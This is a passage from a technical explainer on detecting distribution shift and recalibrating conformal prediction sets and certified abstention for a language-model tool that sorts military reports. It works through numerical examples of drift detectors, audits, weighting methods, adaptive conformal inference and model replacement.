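| CUSUM on embedding distance | 98% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Counts of predicted categories | 94% | 98% | 99% | 64% | 10% |

Both CUSUM detectors missed a change in category frequencies because each item still looked familiar and the model's confidence scores stayed the same. The third detector compares how often each category is predicted across 50 items with its usual frequency, and it found the change after about 36 items. It needs little enough computation to run on any tool with a fixed list of answers, though its false alarm rate was twice the intended 5%.

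None of these detectors uses correct answers, so none can detect a change of meaning, such as the new rule that files drone repairs under air activity. They can also flag a harmless change, such as a new layout that the sorter still handles well.

### Betting against exchangeability

A team that repeats an ordinary test every day will eventually get a false alarm. A *conformal test martingale* avoids this by keeping a running bet that the reports are not exchangeable. It ranks each new report's score among all the scores so far and computes $p_t$, the share that are at least as high, breaking ties at random. If the reports are exchangeable, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The program starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and updates it after each report:

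$$M_t = M_{t-1}\, f(p_t), \qquad \int_0^1 f(p)\,dp = 1.$$

For example, $f$ could be 1.5 when $p_t$ is below one half and 0.5 otherwise. If the reports are exchangeable, the bet gains nothing on average, and a stake that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team checks it. If a change makes 70% of the $p_t$ values fall below one half, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 40 reports.

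The stake shrinks while nothing changes, in this example by half about every five reports. A bet that began months before a change would have almost nothing left to grow from. CUSUM versions in effect restart the bet when the stake runs low, which leads to occasional false alarms. The method is still developing, and PMLR's *Fourteenth Symposium on Conformal and Probabilistic Prediction with Applications* (2025) includes papers on a conformal CUSUM procedure and on martingales for recurring drift.

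The choice of score determines which changes the bet can detect. A score based only on the report's text or the tool's confidence does not detect new meanings, and neither do the input-drift tests. The nonconformity score of the correct category can detect them, but only as fast as analysts supply labels. With either score, a change confined to 2% of the reports could go unnoticed for a long time.

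### Auditing filed reports

Random audits measure the error rate directly. If analysts check 5% of the 1,200 reports filed each day, they check 60 reports, which takes two hours at two minutes each. Over five days they check 300, and should expect about 6 errors if the selective risk is 2% and about 18 if it has risen to 6%.

If the team sets the alarm at 11 or more errors in five days, a risk of 2% would trigger it by chance in about 4% of five-day periods, or about three times a year. A risk of 6% would trigger it in 97% of periods. The unfamiliar type of report that raised the sorter's selective risk to 5.6% would very probably trigger it too.

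Smaller changes are harder to catch. A rise from 2% to 3% would have less than a one-in-three chance of triggering the alarm in any five-day period. The audits also include few examples of rare categories. If the sorter files 20 cyber reports a day, analysts check only about one, so the team should audit a larger share of reports in rare categories. If every auditor misunderstands a new rule in the same way, they will all repeat the mistake in the audit.

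Audits are still the best single check for the sorter, because they respond to any change that increases errors in filed reports. The label-free tests give a faster warning and can help identify the cause.

### Weighting old cases that resemble new ones

Suppose urgent reports rise from 10% of the stream to 50%. Set coverage was 94% on routine reports and 54% on urgent ones, so the average falls from 90% to 74%. *Weighted conformal prediction* repairs the average by giving more weight to the old cases that resemble current reports. The weight of a report $x$ is the ratio of its frequency in the new stream to its frequency in the old one. The threshold is the smallest score $q$ for which

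$$\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w_i \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i + w_{\text{new}}\Bigr).$$

Urgent reports are five times as common as before, and routine ones are 5/9 as common, so each urgent case should count nine times as much as a routine one. When the change is less obvious, the team can train a classifier to tell old reports from new ones. If the training set has equal numbers of each, a report with a 90% predicted probability of being new gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9.

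Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. Its *effective sample size* is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 50 reports have weight 9 and 450 have weight 1, the effective sample size is 900²/4,500 = 180. The standard deviation of set coverage therefore grows from 1.3 percentage points with 500 equally weighted reports to roughly 2.2.

The method is valid only if a given report would still belong in the same category as before, and if the old data contain reports like the new ones. Two warning signs that the old data lack such reports are a very small effective sample size and many lists containing every category, which happens when a new report's own weight is too large. Here the old weights total 900, so with a 10% tolerance, any report weighted above 100 gets all six categories.

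The exact binomial bound used for abstention is based on counts of whole cases, so it doesn't apply to weighted ones. To certify a threshold for the new mix, the team could keep all 50 urgent reports and a random 50 of the routine ones. This matches the new proportions but leaves only 100 cases.

### A version for language-model prompts

*Domain-shift-aware conformal prediction*, which Lin and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, estimates the weights from prompt embeddings, because nearly every prompt is unique and estimating them from raw text is impractical. A classifier learns to distinguish the embeddings of old prompts from those of an unlabeled batch of new ones, and its output gives the weights.

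The method also replaces the new prompt's weight with the largest weight among the old cases. An unusual prompt then can't make the tool list every option, and the whole batch can share one threshold. In the urgent-report example, the replacement weight is 9, which is only 1% of the total.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on the same 272 pairs of exam subjects and 16 open models on which ordinary conformal prediction often missed its 90% target. Median coverage rose for every model, and the gains were generally largest where the ordinary method had failed worst. The lists became modestly longer, and coverage still fell short on some pairs. Three embedding models and three kinds of classifier gave similar results, which suggests that a team needn't search for the perfect combination.

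The method does not restore the original guarantee, because its proven coverage is 90% minus a term for the remaining difference between old and new scores, which is unknown without labels. The experiments changed only the subject of multiple-choice questions and did not test a new model, a new meaning or a change over time. The sorter's team could try the method once it had a reasonable batch of allied reports, but it should label some of them to check whether coverage has recovered.

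### Correcting for changed category frequencies

When a cyber campaign makes cyber reports more common, the right weight for each category is its new share divided by its old one. The team doesn't know the new share, but it can estimate it from the sorter's own predictions. For a single category, let $m$ be the share of reports the sorter now assigns to it, $h$ the share of true members it assigns there, and $f$ the share of other reports it wrongly assigns there. The true share is then

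$$\pi = \frac{m - f}{h - f}.$$

Before the campaign, 40 of the day's 2,000 reports concern cyber incidents. The sorter labels 20 of them correctly and wrongly labels 20 other reports as cyber, so $h$ is 50% and $f$ is about 1%. During the campaign, it labels 216 reports as cyber, or 10.8%. The formula gives a true share of 20%, nearly twice the raw share. With all six categories, the same calculation uses the full table of true and predicted categories, as in the black-box correction that Saeed and colleagues cite.

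The team can then multiply each probability by its category's weight and divide each result by their sum. For the network-outage reports, this gives the correct 42% for maintenance. To correct the prediction sets, the team gives each calibration case the weight of its true category and applies the weighted threshold rule.

This correction works if reports within each category still look the same and the estimates of $h$ and $f$ are good. The threshold set has only about ten cyber reports, so the measured $h$ could easily be anywhere from 20% to 80%, which would move the estimated cyber share from 52% down to 12%. The correction is unreliable if the estimate varies this widely or comes out negative. Labeling a few hundred current reports would give a more reliable estimate.

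### Allowing for a worst case

A team that can't identify the change may choose to guard against any change up to a certain size. Because coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between old and new cases, a team that assumes a distance of no more than $d$ can calibrate with a stricter tolerance:

$$\alpha_{\text{robust}} = \alpha - d.$$

For a 90% target and a distance of 5%, the tolerance falls to 5%, and the threshold moves from the 451st to the 476th smallest score. The lists get longer, but average coverage stays at least 90% for any change within that distance, including a change of meaning. At a distance of 10%, the tolerance is zero and every list must contain all six categories.

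The weakness of these *robust sets* is that someone has to guess $d$. If audited lists contain the correct category less than 90% of the time, the guess was probably too small. If the lists are nearly always full, a worst-case guarantee is probably impractical for this tool.

### Adjusting after every miss

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, needs no description of the change. It adjusts the working tolerance after each labeled case:

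$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the list missed the correct category and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a 10% target miss rate and a step size of 0.02, a miss lowers the tolerance by 0.018 and a hit raises it by 0.002, so one miss cancels nine hits. If misses become more common, the tolerance falls and the lists grow.

The method never assumes exchangeability. For any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chooses, the average miss rate over $T$ labeled cases satisfies

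$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With these settings and a starting tolerance of 10%, the right side is 46/T, which is 2.3 percentage points after 2,000 cases and 1 point after 4,600.

This guarantee applies only to the long-run average. A tool that covers every report on nine days and none on the tenth meets it exactly. The tolerance can go below zero, where the tool lists every category, or above one, where it lists none. If the working tolerance swings between these extremes, the tool has serious failures that the average does not show.

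### Late and missing labels

Late labels can cause this. Suppose labels for all 2,000 daily reports arrive overnight, and allied reports have reduced coverage to 78%. The tool gives analysts 440 incomplete lists before it can adjust, then applies all the adjustments at once.

| Day | Working tolerance | Lists | Misses | Overnight adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | Usual length | 440 | −4.8 |
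| 2 | −4.7 | All six categories | 0 | +4.0 |
| 3 | −0.7 | All six categories | 0 | +4.0 |
| 4 | 3.3 | Empty | 2,000 | −36.0 |

Nine days of full lists follow, then another day of empty ones. Coverage averages 90% over each ten-day cycle, but the lists are useless every day. The team could prevent the swings by adjusting the tolerance once a day, based on that day's miss rate. The tolerance would then fall by only 0.24 percentage points a day, so it would take at least 20 days to go from 10% to 5%.

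Missing labels are a bigger problem when they are not missing at random. If only the 800 deferred reports get labels, the method learns only from the hardest cases. Of the 200 incomplete lists on a normal day, about 176 belong to deferred reports, a miss rate of 22%. The method would therefore lower the tolerance and lengthen the lists, although nothing had changed. Counting unlabeled reports as hits would instead make it underestimate the miss rate.

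A random 5% sample of all reports avoids this bias but supplies only 100 labels a day. At that rate, collecting the 4,600 labels needed to bring the bound down to 1 point would take 46 days. Adaptive conformal inference is therefore a poor fit for a sorter whose labels come from busy analysts. It suits tasks where outcomes arrive quickly and automatically, such as forecasts of daily fuel use.

### Screening out unfamiliar questions

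The tool could instead decline any question that seems unlike the calibration set. Wang and colleagues presented such a screen, SConU, at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It computes the model's uncertainty $u$ about each question, measured by entropy, and compares it with the uncertainty on $n$ calibration questions:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : u_i \ge u_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}.$$

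If nine of 500 calibration questions were at least as uncertain as the new one, $p$ is 10/501, or about 2%. The tool declines questions whose $p$ is at or below a chosen level. A stricter version counts a calibration question only if its prediction set contained the correct answer.

In the test that applied a psychology threshold to other exam subjects, the worst miss rate was 83%, in mathematics. Screening reduced it to 15%, well below the 28% limit. The stricter version met the limit across subjects. But a buyer can't judge whether this improvement is worthwhile without knowing how many questions the screen removed. Wang and colleagues set the screening level equal to the error limit, so a 28% limit allows the tool to decline up to 28% of familiar questions. With the stricter version, all the accepted questions had one-answer sets, most with no errors, which suggests that mainly easy questions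 remained.

Like other entropy scores, the screen can also treat mostly wrong answers as being as certain as mostly right ones, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The Air Force program that was highly confident on data from an unfamiliar sensor would probably have passed such a screen. SConU's cross-subject test covered only exam topics, so the screen's performance on changed meanings or deliberate deception is unknown.

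### Certified abstention and gated updates

SHIFT-JEV certifies an abstention threshold with the exact binomial bound, monitors the stream for changes, and becomes stricter after an alarm. Its confidence score comes from a small model trained to predict errors from the entropy, the highest probability, the gap between the top two options and the number of options.

Saeed and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models in nine changed settings, with three training runs each, for 27 tests per model. The settings covered new subjects, changed category frequencies, queries that fit no listed option, and option lists that were reordered, reworded or extended. The table shows the average answer rate and how many tests exceeded a 10% limit on selective risk.

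| Rule for answering | Answer rate, 0.6B model | Tests over limit | Answer rate, 4B model | Tests over limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 43% | 15 | 56% | 5 |
| Learned score, certified threshold | 38% | 5 | 56% | 3 |
| Answer when the prediction set has one option | 54% | 14 | 74% | 9 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 33% | 4 | 60% | 6 |
| Stricter of two certified thresholds | 33% | 3 | 53% | 2 |

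The learned score helped the smaller model a great deal, but the full system's additional components added little. The last rule certifies one threshold on familiar data and another on two substitute shifts, then applies the stricter one to everything. It had the fewest failures, but the researchers found it only after seeing the results and say it needs confirmation. At a 5% limit, the full system answered almost nothing, so it had no failures on either model.

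Becoming stricter after an alarm also gave mixed results. On general-knowledge questions, the share of streams over the limit fell from 98% to 44% with the smaller model but only from 100% to 84% with the larger one. Many of the remaining errors were made with high confidence.

When a labeled batch arrives from a new source, the system can also retrain the model instead of only applying a post-hoc correction. A gate accepts the update only if it significantly improves accuracy on 80 held-out items and lowers accuracy on older material by no more than five percentage points. The gate correctly rejected every update on unchanged data. With the larger model, it also rejected a real gain of 2.5 to 7.5 points on financial news because 80 items were too few to confirm it.

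Each update needs a new certificate, and 160 labeled items proved too few for a reliable one. On financial news, the retrained smaller model answered about 5 of 400 test items and got 2 wrong, while the larger one answered 22 of 300 and got 6 wrong. Both error rates far exceeded the 10% limit. The models are also far smaller than those on GenAI.mil, and the tests did not include changed meanings, adversaries or replacement models.

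### Replacing the model

A new model is the one change the headquarters can usually prepare for. The sorter's retained labels make a full recalibration possible within days:

1. **Run the new model on the 1,500 retained reports.** The team uses the same prompt, temperature and software settings that it will use in service. This takes less computing than one ordinary day's reports. It also corrects any labels that a newer rule has made obsolete.
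2. **Refit the corrections.** The team fits the temperature on the rescaling set, fixes it, and then sets new thresholds on the threshold set. It carries over no number from the old model.
3. **Test on recent reports.** The retained reports may no longer resemble the stream. A random 5% of each day's filed and deferred reports gives 500 labeled cases in five days, of which the new model should answer about 300. It passes a 5% limit on selective risk with at most 8 errors.
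4. **Test important categories separately.** If a category fails or has too few cases, the team defers every report that the new model assigns to it until the category passes.

A model with a true selective risk of 2% would pass the third step about 85% of the time, while one with a risk of 8.3% would almost never pass. After a failure, the team needs fresh reports for the next attempt.

Suppose the cyber category fails. Analysts then handle all 40 reports a day that the model assigns to cyber, which takes a little over three hours. The model keeps sorting these reports in the background, and the team compares its hidden answers with the analysts' categories. Certifying a 5% limit takes at least 59 cases. If half of the model's cyber answers are still wrong, the category will stay with the analysts. This rule would miss cyber reports that the model assigns to other categories, so a cautious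 team would also defer any report whose prediction set includes cyber.

If the whole model fails, deferring every report to analysts isn't realistic, because reviewing all 2,000 would take 167 hours a day, or 21 analysts. The headquarters therefore needs to keep the old model running until the new one passes its test, and its contract should require the supplier to keep both available during the test.
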